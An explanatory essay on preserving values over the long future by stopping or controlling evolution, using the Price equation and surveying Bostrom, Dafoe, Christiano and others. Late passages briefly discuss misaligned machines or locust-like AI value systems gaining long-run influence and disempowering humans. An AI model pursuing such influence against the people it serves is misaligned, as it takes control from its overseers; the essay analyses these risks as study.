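# Preserving values over the long future by stopping evolution

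## What evolution needs and what it means to lock in values

A civilisation's values are what its people and institutions try to bring about or treat as binding. The agents that hold these values, such as people, firms and software, are eventually replaced. If agents with different values leave more successors, those values spread and, after enough generations, prevail, whether or not anyone wanted them to. Some writers on the long-term future conclude that a civilisation can keep the values it wants only by stopping or controlling evolution among the agents that hold them.

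Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. It lists five claims about the far future. One is that Darwinian pressure will drive intelligent life to spread through the stars and evolve toward maximal reproductive fitness. Another, which Forethought defends, is that people could hold many features of society fixed for millions or trillions of years, and that which features they fix depends on what happens early on.

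Evolution by natural selection requires a few conditions and stops if any of them is missing. The proposal is to remove one of them, which should preserve the chosen values. Whether that works depends on what exactly the conditions are, and on whether anything besides evolution changes values.

### Lewontin's conditions

The usual list of conditions for evolution comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do too. Fitness here means the expected number of successors that an agent's traits give it in a given environment, not its health or merit. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long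 as all three principles hold.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the heritability principle is slightly off, because the trait has to be heritable rather than fitness. Lewontin himself later worded the principle this way. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, but in the next generation height has no effect on number of offspring. The population got taller even though fitness was not heritable. Parent and offspring need only be more alike in the trait than two individuals picked at random, one from each generation.

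Nothing on the list requires genes. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just the same if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Natural selection doesn't require competition for resources either. If two strains of bacteria have more food than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other, so a future of plenty would not by itself end evolution. In Lewontin's smallest example, Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed a copying enzyme, raw materials and a single molecule of RNA in a test tube. Copying errors produced mutants, and under the right conditions the faster-copying mutants took over. A mutant resistant to a certain inhibitor had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present. It then doubled in 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 for the original RNA, but without the inhibitor both doubled every minute.

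Larger things, such as customs and firms, also meet the conditions. A custom gains successors when the young take it up or neighbours imitate it, and a firm does when it opens branches or rivals copy its methods. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the mathematics of selection to online communities and suggests that researchers who study organisations could reasonably do the same. For software, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer as it grew slow and unreliable, Microsoft retired it in 2022, and its replacement runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, the rival that had beaten it. On Godfrey-Smith's account, it makes no difference that people designed and chose these things on purpose, because variation need not be random and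 the line between natural and artificial selection is unimportant.

The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle raises a better objection in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020). The machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes. People who pick up a song or a norm usually have aims other than copying it, and they alter it along the way, often in a consistent direction. Nettle therefore says culture is a system of inheritance only metaphorically. Culture still meets Lewontin's conditions, for which loose resemblance is enough, but these alterations greatly affect how much anyone would gain by stopping selection.

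### Value drift, lock-in and singletons

Value drift is any change over time in the values that guide a person, institution or civilisation. Evolution is one possible cause, but values can also drift without reproduction, such as when someone reads a book and changes her mind about what matters.

Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or institutions stays in force for a very long time with little chance of change. By Forethought's definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of forms has any real chance afterwards. In global value lock-in, powerful actors could at first have ended up with many different values, but later they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. The term applies to periods of at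 least millions of years.

A more familiar definition of lock-in, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), is that the key aspects of a civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids this definition because it requires saying for whom the change is impossible. For example, it is unclear whether a machine built to dislike a certain change has the option of making it. The probabilistic definition avoids this problem, but Forethought admits that it has drawbacks. It treats a thoughtful society that has made up its mind but would still listen to a new argument the same as one that fixed its first rash guess, and it counts human extinction as lock-in.

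The remaining term is singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. The idea interests Bostrom partly because he thinks a singleton could change which traits succeed and so avoid terrible evolutionary paths.

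A singleton and lock-in can each exist without the other. A world republic would be a singleton, but its voters might revise its values every decade. Lock-in of a sort could also happen with no one in charge. Forethought gives the example of many groups setting off into space in different directions until coordination among them becomes permanently infeasible.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price developed an equation that can be used to calculate how much of a given value drift is due to evolution.

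Give every agent a number $z$ for the trait of interest, and let $w$ be the number of successors it leaves. Let $\Delta z$ be its transmission change, the difference between the average trait of its successors and its own. Bars stand for averages over the population. Then

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

In words, mean fitness times the change in the average trait equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, plus the average of the product of fitness and transmission change. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

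The proof starts from the average trait among the successors, which is $\mathrm{E}(w(z+\Delta z))/\bar{w}$ because each agent counts once for every successor it leaves. Multiplying this average by $\bar{w}$ and subtracting $\bar{w}\bar{z}$ leaves $\mathrm{E}(wz)-\bar{w}\bar{z}$, which is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, plus $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$.

Price's equation doesn't depend on biology or any other fact about the world. Critics have compared it to a footballer's answer when asked how his team will win: "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison and replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer. On his reading, the equation defines selection as the covariance term and groups everything else under transmission, but predicts nothing. This suits the present subject because the equation puts value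 drift on the left and its causes on the right.

The covariance can be split further. By the definition of correlation, it is the product of three factors:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \text{correlation}(w,z) \times \text{spread in } w \times \text{spread in } z$$

where "spread" is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. Each factor matches one way of stopping evolution. If every agent holds the same values, there is no variation and the spread in values is zero. If every agent leaves the same number of successors, there is no differential reproduction and the spread in fitness is zero. And if agents leave different numbers of successors but the numbers have nothing to do with their values, there is no selection and the correlation is zero. A single zero wipes out the whole product.

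This matching is a way to organize the proposals, not a result from the literature. Gardner, following Price, uses two factors, the slope of fitness on the trait and the variance of the trait. Three factors are more useful here because the slope does not distinguish a birth quota from a subsidy for the holders of a losing value, which are very different policies.

Heredity, the remaining item on Lewontin's list, is not one of the three. A civilisation could stop natural selection by randomising its values every generation, but it would then lose the values it set out to protect.

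### Keepers and defectors

In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, 90 are "keepers" of a value that slightly slows their growth, such as a duty to give away part of their surplus. The other 10 are "defectors", who put everything into growth and so grow 10% faster per generation. Every successor has exactly the same values as its parent.

Suppose each keeper leaves 1 successor and each defector 1.1 on average. After one generation there are 90 keepers and 11 defectors, and the keepers' share has fallen from 90% to 89.1%, a change too small to notice. But the advantage compounds, and the keepers' share falls below half by the 24th generation and below 1% by the 72nd. No keeper line has died out by then, and there are still 90 keepers among about 9,600 defectors.

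The Price equation gives the same answer. If a keeper scores 1 and a defector 0, the average trait is the keepers' share. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.01. The correlation between values and fitness is −1, since every keeper has lower fitness than every defector. Multiplying this by the spread in fitness, 0.03, and the spread in values, 0.3, gives −0.009. Transmission change is zero because copying is exact. Dividing −0.009 by mean fitness gives a change of −0.0089, which reduces the keepers' share from 0.9 to 0.891.

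The change is also faster when values vary more. The keepers' share falls by 0.9 of a percentage point in the first generation but by about 2.4 points around the 24th, when the two groups are nearly equal in size and values vary most. How many years the change takes depends on the length of a generation. At 25 years each, 72 generations take 1,800 years, but Hendrycks thinks that several generations of AI systems could pass in minutes.

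Any of the three removals stops the decline. Convert the ten defectors and there is nothing left to select. Hold every agent to one successor and the shares freeze at 90 and 10. Or let growth vary but cut its link to the value: if half of the keepers and half of the defectors grow by 10% while the rest stand still, 94.5 keepers and 10.5 defectors result, and the share is again 90%. The link need not even be causal to do damage. If defectors merely happen to own better machines, Godfrey-Smith would deny that there is natural selection on the value itself, but the keepers lose ground all the same. (Pure luck in who leaves successors, or random drift, can shift the shares as well.)

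### The term that remains

All three removals act on the covariance. None of them touches $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, the transmission term.

In genetics this hardly matters, because DNA copying is faithful and the term is usually close to zero. In culture it can matter more than selection. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, and selection made the songs simpler. In another, learners chose teachers at random, so there was no selection, but they forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious, and the songs still became simpler. In a third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, but the songs became simpler because forgetting had a stronger effect than selection. The curves for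 the three runs look almost identical. Because the singers and rates are invented, the simulation shows what can happen, not how often it does.

Software that designs its own successors might have a large transmission term for a different reason. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) derives the Price equation in its biological form, then argues that such systems would be very different from biological ones because a designed successor may have little in common with its parent.

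Transmission change also brings back variation that a population has removed. In a population of 100 keepers and no defectors, one keeper's successor might lapse, just once. If the defector's line then grows at the usual rate, defectors are in the majority 49 generations later. So a population that removes variation must also keep it out in every later generation.

The proposal's worth therefore depends on whether stopping evolution is necessary for preserving values and whether it is sufficient. Arithmetic alone does not rule out that it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

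On necessity, suppose that the defectors keep their full 10% advantage but 8.2% of their successors return to the value in each generation. The keepers then stay at about 90% indefinitely, even though selection continues to act against them. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The rich have more children and wealth is strongly heritable, but some children end up poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel, so the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth.

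Preventing selection is not sufficient to preserve values. Suppose that every agent leaves exactly one successor, so that selection is impossible, but 1% of the keepers' successors become defectors in each generation and no defector's successor ever becomes a keeper. The keepers' share falls to 89.1% in the first generation, the same as under selection. It drops below half by the 59th generation and below 1% by the 448th.

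## The case that evolution must be brought under control

The keepers lost ground to the defectors only because their value was assumed to slow their growth. Anyone who wants to stop evolution needs a reason to think that the things people care about really would leave their holders with fewer successors. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) made the argument that later writers on the subject keep returning to.

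### The Panglossian view

Bostrom begins with an optimistic view that he rejects, which he calls Panglossian after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. On this view, the past gives us good grounds for expecting evolution to keep producing good outcomes, whether genes, ideas or technologies are evolving. Life on Earth went from simple replicators to creatures with minds and language, and over the past few centuries people have become richer, longer-lived and better organised.

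One objection is that evolution's record of progress on Earth may be luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, long before it produces intelligent observers. Observers on the other 0.1% would look back on unbroken progress from microbes to themselves, just as people on Earth do. They would see this whether the progress was nearly inevitable or a fluke, so their history is no evidence that it was nearly inevitable. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

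The effect covers only what had to happen for observers to exist. It doesn't cover the gains in health and wealth since 1800, because people in 1300 could observe the world without them. Bostrom also allows that a closer study of evolutionary history might get around the effect.

He puts more weight on another objection, that even a nearly inevitable rise need not continue. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler, and asks whether life could keep becoming more complex and intelligent while everything people value disappears.

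### Outsourcing and drudgery

In Bostrom's first scenario, some people become uploads, hypothetical minds made by copying a human brain into software, and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to isolate single faculties of a mind as modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. Uploads now have little reason to do their own arithmetic, put their own thoughts into words or, eventually, run their own lives, because they can rent specialised modules for these tasks. Some would rather do these things themselves, as some people grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and intricate economy with no conscious beings in it to enjoy the wealth.

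Bostrom worries that a complex of modules might have no more consciousness of its own than a multinational company has apart from that of its staff. He does not object to machines as such, and thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

He admits that the most efficient unit might instead be roughly a human mind, if a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, and both work well only with a tailored module in charge. But he sees no strong reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and software can copy and connect its parts in ways that neurons can't.

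In the second scenario, consciousness survives, but the activities that make life worth living become rare or vanish. People enjoy jokes, love, games, art and dancing because a taste for them helped their ancestors reproduce. In the future, the fittest way of life might instead be endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

### Evolutionary disequilibrium

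Life today looks nothing like either scenario. People in rich countries have leisure and spend much of it on activities that don't give them more descendants. Bostrom says this may be only a passing phase.

Few people have a strong desire for descendants as such. If people wanted as many offspring as possible, men would donate all the sperm they could to sperm banks and women would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does. Couples in developed countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's inherited dispositions do not maximise their fitness in their current environment.

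Bostrom expects the gap would close if technology and society froze. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Culture could close it faster, through a creed that prizes large families and forbids contraception. As an early sign, he cites the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that opposes all birth control and whose women have nine children on average. He also cites findings that Catholic women have about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions, and that university-educated women have 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of education. Uploads could close the gap much sooner, because they could copy themselves in days or less.

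Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, calls the present an "age of spandrels". A spandrel is a by-product of evolution that selection did not favour for its own sake. Most science, art and music today does little to help anyone leave more children, and Tomasik thinks that human quirks have an unusual influence on the future while this lasts. The economist Robin Hanson also suspects that much of modern culture is maladaptive. A post on his blog, *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, raises the possibility that insular, fertile groups like the Amish will replace it.

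If Bostrom is right about disequilibrium, today's slack is poor evidence that there will be slack in the future. But a return to equilibrium would not necessarily eliminate play or art. Bostrom points out that humans in the Pleistocene, whose instincts fitted their surroundings much better than ours do, already did many of these apparently useless things.

### Play and art as costly signals

He suggests a reason why they did. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a hard-to-fake sign of health. Wit, poetry and lavish parties may similarly advertise intelligence, status or wealth. If advanced minds also needed to advertise such qualities, play and perhaps even consciousness might survive because they served that purpose.

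Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. Second, better ways of proving one's qualities may become available. Lenders already check bank statements rather than judging a borrower's wealth by their watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make poetry unnecessary as proof. Third, a costly signal need not be valuable in itself. For example, at potlatch ceremonies, rival chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed huge amounts of property.

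These points weaken the hope that signalling will preserve play, but play may have other uses. If it also helps a mind learn or find new approaches to its work, it could remain useful after courtship and showing off disappear.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interest in things like hobbies. Fitter rivals could outcompete them in two ways. In the first, the rivals gradually take their resources until no eudaemonic agents are left. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and the wealth shrink. The 90 keepers who ended up among about 9,600 defectors lost only in the second way.

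The extinction of eudaemonic agents isn't certain. Unlike plants, intelligent agents can make treaties, and Bostrom thinks that even in an open war over resources, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance and gain permanent protection.

Bostrom still regards a dwindling eudaemonic share as a disaster, because the rivals would use up matter and sunlight that could have gone to better purposes. The loss could be enormous for someone who wants as much good as possible, but someone who only wants a certain way of life to continue somewhere would lose nothing. Bostrom concedes that efficient rivals might do good on balance if they increased total resources. If the eudaemonic share fell from 90% to 10% while total resources grew a hundredfold, eudaemonic agents would have about eleven times as much as before.

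### Bostrom's conclusion

Bostrom argues that fitter agents don't necessarily deserve to win, though some people might feel they do. If a plague killed every mammal, he says, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result.

Bostrom doubts that a free market would make control of evolution unnecessary, even though people who value art and leisure could pay to keep them going. More productive rivals might rob the eudaemonic agents, by force or by lobbying for unfair laws, and would reach unclaimed territory in space first. The preferences of the eudaemonic agents or their offspring might change. Their survival is also a public good. A million people may all want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, and spends the money on something else.

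Bostrom therefore sees only two remedies. A civilisation could prevent non-eudaemonic types from arising, or it could change what is fit, so that eudaemonic traits bring the most successors. In terms of the Price equation, the first removes variation in values, and the second changes the correlation between values and fitness. He rejects the first except as an auxiliary measure. Careful copying might eliminate random errors, but growth, learning and new combinations of modules would still produce unexpected changes, and a society static enough to prevent them would be undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they got the chance, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He therefore relies on the second remedy, which could be applied through taxes and subsidies, and argues that only a singleton could do this without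 losing to less scrupulous rivals.

The list of remedies seems incomplete. The keepers held their 90% share despite a permanent disadvantage when enough of the defectors' successors returned to the value. Bostrom mentions in passing that such returns would have to balance any defections, but he doesn't count them as a remedy.

He concludes that if the default course of evolution leads to the loss of what people value, the only way to avoid this is to take control of evolution, which requires a singleton. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that the default is bad. He also doesn't claim that anyone should start building a singleton now, since doing so might increase other risks, such as permanent global tyranny.

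### Futures that almost no one would choose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Under this definition, an evolutionary future could be good or bad. A compromise among the leading powers counts as a chosen future even if none of them is fully satisfied, and so does a world where firms compete in a market that someone set up for that purpose.

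Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it. Stone Age people had no way to make such a decision for the whole species.

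This is good evidence that competition can impose a way of life that makes people worse off. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's scenarios, because farmers lost health but kept their music, friendships and consciousness.

The modern world seems to offer more freedom from competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and would probably make them more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious advantage. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last.

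One argument for controlling evolution is that population growth could eventually push income per head down to subsistence. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much, income per head must at some point stop growing, and further population growth could then reduce it. People who are struggling to survive have little to spare for anything else. This prediction depends on the population continuing to grow, which requires some group to want children, or copies of themselves, enough to overcome the present reluctance to have children.

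The practices best suited to a given level of technology take time to displace the rest, and lately technology has changed before they could. If technology stops changing, selection will have time to finish. For uploads that copy themselves within days, even a short pause in technological progress would be long enough.

### Value erosion

Competition can also change what people do without replacing them. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) describes a race to build advanced AI in which each developer has a reason to cut corners on safety. He argues that whenever something of value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition pushes decision-makers to sacrifice it. He calls this value erosion, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In an interview with 80,000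 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe said that when one group has an advantage, all the others must adopt its methods or lose their resources to it.

A later chapter by Dafoe (2022) gives an example from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before the US Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. A government that accepted this answer would give up some domestic competition to keep up with a foreign rival.

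Much of this belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. A firm that gives up its customers' privacy under pressure has changed its own conduct, rather than dying out and leaving a ruthless successor. Giving everyone the same number of successors would therefore not stop value erosion while firms and states had other reasons to fear falling behind. Bostrom describes a similar effect, in which powers that expect to lose a competition abandon their eudaemonic policies before any rival has overrun them.

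A common objection is that centuries of technological progress and military rivalry have left people better off. Dafoe answers that life did not obviously improve after earlier revolutions such as farming. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come from special conditions, in which machines made human labour more productive, knowledge economies rewarded educated and free workers, and national power came to depend on citizens' support. AI could reverse this if it replaced workers more than it helped them and made rulers less dependent on their citizens.

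If this explanation is right, freedom and education were competitive advantages for about two hundred years. In that case, the same value can reduce fitness under one technology and increase it under another, so it is hard to say in general that what people value reduces fitness.

### Does what people value cost fitness?

Assadi argues that some loss is likely because being fit and being good are different properties, and it would be strange if they matched perfectly. This is hard to deny, but we can't tell from it how large the mismatch is.

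Carlsmith (2025) gives a more specific reason in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a talk about whether good values have built-in disadvantages. He worries about "locust-like" value systems, which pursue growth and power for their own sake. An agent that cares about beauty or preventing suffering must eventually spend resources on them, while a locust can put the same resources into further growth. Estimates of the total damage are guesswork. One commenter on the talk thought that leaving the locusts unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but wanted serious countermeasures in case defenders lacked a sufficient advantage in space.

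*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) points out that such arguments assume that human values are unfit. This assumption needs defending, because competition among our ancestors helped to produce those values. It may also hold for only some values. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep returning one another's favours, because cooperation benefits them, but is much less sure about compassion for those with nothing to offer in return, such as animals. He also warns that it's easy to construct convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions.

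The available measurements don't show well which values will spread. Bostrom's fertility figures show that people with some beliefs and ways of life have fewer children today, but values can also spread by recruitment. University education has spread widely even though graduates have fewer children, because universities take in the children of people who never attended one. Bostrom also describes the present as a disequilibrium, so what succeeds now is a weak guide to what will succeed later.

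To test the outsourcing scenario, researchers would have to compare the cost of a whole mind with that of a set of modules doing the same work. They would also need an agreed way to tell whether either was conscious. The drudgery scenario would be easier to test if uploads existed. Researchers could make two copies of one mind, give only one of them leisure, and compare their output after a year. Even if the rested copy produced more, a differently built mind might need no rest.

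Even a small growth advantage for defectors eventually ends the keepers' majority, unless enough of the defectors' successors return to the value. Suppose the defectors in the original population of 90 keepers and 10 defectors grow faster by a fraction $s$ per generation. The ratio of keepers to defectors starts at 9 and is divided by $1+s$ each generation, so the keepers lose their majority after about $\ln 9/\ln(1+s)$ generations, or roughly $2.2/s$ when $s$ is small. The keepers stay at 90% if a fraction $0.9s/(1+s)$ of the defectors' successors return to the value in each generation.

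| Defectors' advantage per generation | Generations until keepers are a minority | Years, at 25 per generation | Return flow that holds keepers at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 600 | 8.2% |
| 1% | 221 | about 5,500 | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 2,199 | about 55,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 21,974 | about 550,000 | 0.009% |

Over the periods that matter for lock-in, then, almost any steady disadvantage is enough to end the keepers' majority. Without a return flow, they could keep it for a million years only if their disadvantage were at most about one successor in 18,000 per generation. If a generation lasted a day, the limit would be about one in 166 million, a difference no conceivable survey could detect.

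The growth disadvantage does have to be steady, however. If a value slows growth by 1% in one era and speeds it up by 1% in the next, the two effects roughly cancel, and Dafoe's account of the industrial era suggests that such reversals can happen. The smaller the disadvantage, the fewer of the defectors' successors need to return to the value to offset it. A 0.1% disadvantage is offset if about one in 1,100 of them returns in each generation, which ordinary persuasion might achieve. But persuasion works only on minds that can still change, so exact copying, which would protect the keepers' successors from lapsing, would also prevent the defectors' successors from ever returning.

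## The case that values can survive open competition

The keepers lost their majority because they gave away their surplus in every generation. A keeper who cares about the state of the world in ten thousand years can instead grow as fast as any defector now, and start giving away her surplus once there is no room left to grow.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this case in 2013, in a passage that Tomasik quotes at length. He wrote that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people would first gather resources and defend herself, just as a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself would, because she needs the resources for her own ends. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't favour either of them until they behave differently. Carl Shulman had made a similar point about space colonisation in 2012. If they are right, good values could survive without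 anyone stopping evolution.

### Selection for patience

Few creatures have ever behaved this way. Christiano explains that evolved animals follow drives that bring rewards soon, rather than working backwards from a distant goal. An animal with an urge to help others does so right away and is immediately worse off, while one with an urge to accumulate keeps accumulating. Agents who could plan far ahead would accumulate first, whichever urge they had. Christiano concludes that "what natural selection selects for is patience".

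The effect is easiest to see with money. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One reinvests all her returns, and the other spends three-fifths of hers. After a century, the first has about 18 times as much as the second.

In his blog post *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson also expects competition to favour planners eventually, but he admits that this has been slow. It took a lot of cultural selection to get farmers to plan a year ahead, saving grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at longer ones. Part of the problem is incentives, since a failed five-year plan can wreck a career, while a fifty-year plan may not fail until the planner's career is over. A later post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, adds that a child shares only half of a parent's genes and so gets only half as much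 of the parent's attention, a discount that would not apply to exact copies. These are forecasts, though, and so far both the winners and the losers of competition have been short-sighted.

Tomasik doubts that patience is much of an advantage over clever short-term strategy. Corporations and rich people have great influence over governments, and he doesn't see how caring about the year one million would help anyone displace them. Far-sighted altruists might try to shape AGI early, but rich egoists will invest in AI companies too. Egoists aren't necessarily impatient either, since one who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to plan ahead as any altruist. Tomasik therefore expects altruism to survive as a minority value.

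The argument may only need to show that altruists can keep roughly their current share, not that they will win. Even a small share could produce much of the good in the future, because people who care only about themselves have little reason to create happy lives beyond their own.

### When the keepers match the defectors

Suppose the 90 keepers stop giving and grow by 10% per generation, like the 10 defectors. The correlation between values and number of successors is then zero, so the shares stay at 90% and 10% until growth ends. The keepers can then begin to give from their 90%, having lost only the giving they would have done earlier.

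The keepers may be unable to match the defectors' growth exactly, because they must at least pass their value on and check that it arrived intact. How far their share falls depends on how much this work slows them and how many generations the expansion takes. Suppose expansion ends once the defectors have multiplied by $10^{20}$, roughly the number of stars in a billion galaxies like the Milky Way. If the defectors leave a fraction $s$ more successors than the keepers in each generation, the ratio of keepers to defectors falls from 9 to $9/(1+s)^n$ after $n$ generations.

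| Defectors' growth per generation | Generations until expansion ends | Keepers' final share if $s$ is 0.1% | Keepers' final share if $s$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67 | 89.4% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 483 | 84.7% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 4,628 | 8.1% | almost nothing |

Fast growth protects those who keep their values, because it fills the available room before a small disadvantage has time to compound. A 1% disadvantage is tolerable when the population doubles every generation but ruinous when it grows by only a tenth.

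The case for postponement is strongest in space, where the disadvantage of carrying a value along might be far below 0.1%. A probe that builds more probes at each star needs engines, fuel, factories, star maps and extensive technical knowledge. An instruction to pursue good ends after settlement, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add a billionth to its data and much less to its mass. If this slowed the probes by a trillionth, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Differences in the distances between stars would matter more. The expansion of the universe also puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach, so the lag can't grow forever.

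However, the slowdown from preserving values does have to be that small. Suppose keepers and defectors set out at the same time from stars 10 light-years apart, nothing blocks either group, and the keepers' probes are slower by a fraction $\varepsilon$. If the defectors' speed is 1, the keepers reach a star at distance $x$ from their home, on the side away from the defectors, in time $x/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the defectors reach it in time $x+10$. The keepers get there first only if $x$ is less than about $10/\varepsilon$. If they are 1% slower, they are first only within a ball about 1,000 light-years across, a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. If they are 0.1% slower, the ball is 10,000 light-years across. It spans ten billion light-years only if the keepers are slower by no more than about one part in a billion.

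Keepers who match the defectors must also waste resources as they do. In Carlsmith's talk, colonisers burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. Rivals who want the galaxies for something can agree to slow down, since racing leaves them all worse off. A locust-like rival that values expansion for its own sake has no reason to agree, so the keepers might end up with 90% of a much smaller total. They could stop burning resources as the last reachable galaxies filled up, because extra speed would no longer gain them anything, but they could not recover the galaxies they had already burned.

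### Owners whose machines share their values

A year after his argument about patience, Christiano asked in *Machine intelligence and capital* whether property could preserve the influence of its owners' values. He begins with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls this year's resources also controls the resources they produce next year. People who invest their wealth gain share from people who consume it, until the most patient own nearly everything and the shares stop changing. A person with 1% of the world's resources could then keep 1% for a very long time.

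Christiano calls the model untenable for today's world, mainly because the most important resource is people and nobody can own the next generation's values. If 1% of people share someone's values today, a different percentage may share them in thirty years. Someone who owns 1% of all capital collects only about 0.3% of world income, since most income is wages. Governments also tax or confiscate large fortunes, and owners die and leave their wealth to managers who never have quite the same values.

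He thinks machine intelligence could reverse all of this once it became cheap enough to push human wages below subsistence. Owners could probably set their machines' values. Someone who owned 1% of the machines would collect 1% of the income from both labour and capital. If machines gained political representation, the holders of any particular value would have no special reason to fear redistribution. A machine manager could have exactly the same values as its predecessor and stay in the job indefinitely.

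Accidents make less difference than one might expect. If 1% of everything burns down each year, everyone's growth is lower, but their expected shares don't change. If chance windfalls go to whoever is looking for them, an owner of 1% of the world's machines also owns 1% of the machines that are looking, and so can expect 1% of the windfalls.

Christiano found the prediction plausible but far from certain. He also warned that much of the world's influence could pass to machines with alien values during the transition, in which case ownership would preserve those values instead of human ones.

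*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) offers a historical counterexample. The Industrial Revolution required enormous investment in factories, canals and railways, and when it began, aristocrats held much of the capital and controlled the political system. They still lost their relative power, violently in some countries and peacefully in many others. Countries where they kept control tended not to industrialise fully and fell behind. Christiano's list can explain their decline, because the aristocrats depended on workers, managers and officials with values of their own. Owners of obedient machines might not need such people. The example therefore doesn't refute his prediction, but it shows that a class can own much of the capital at the start of a technological revolution and still lose relative power.

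### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to gain long-run influence, humans with similar resources have a counterpart that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they could use for whatever they turned out to want. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed win in certain games where an extra move never hurts, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the second player's strategy. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips does the same things as the machine until the very end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the machine makes paperclips.

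Christiano offered this as a premise for use in other arguments, and he recognises exceptions. In discussion, he raised the exception that people may hand their resources to a machine with different values because it seems a good idea at the time. He thinks this is worse than dropping out of the competition, since the resources they gave up then serve the machine's values.

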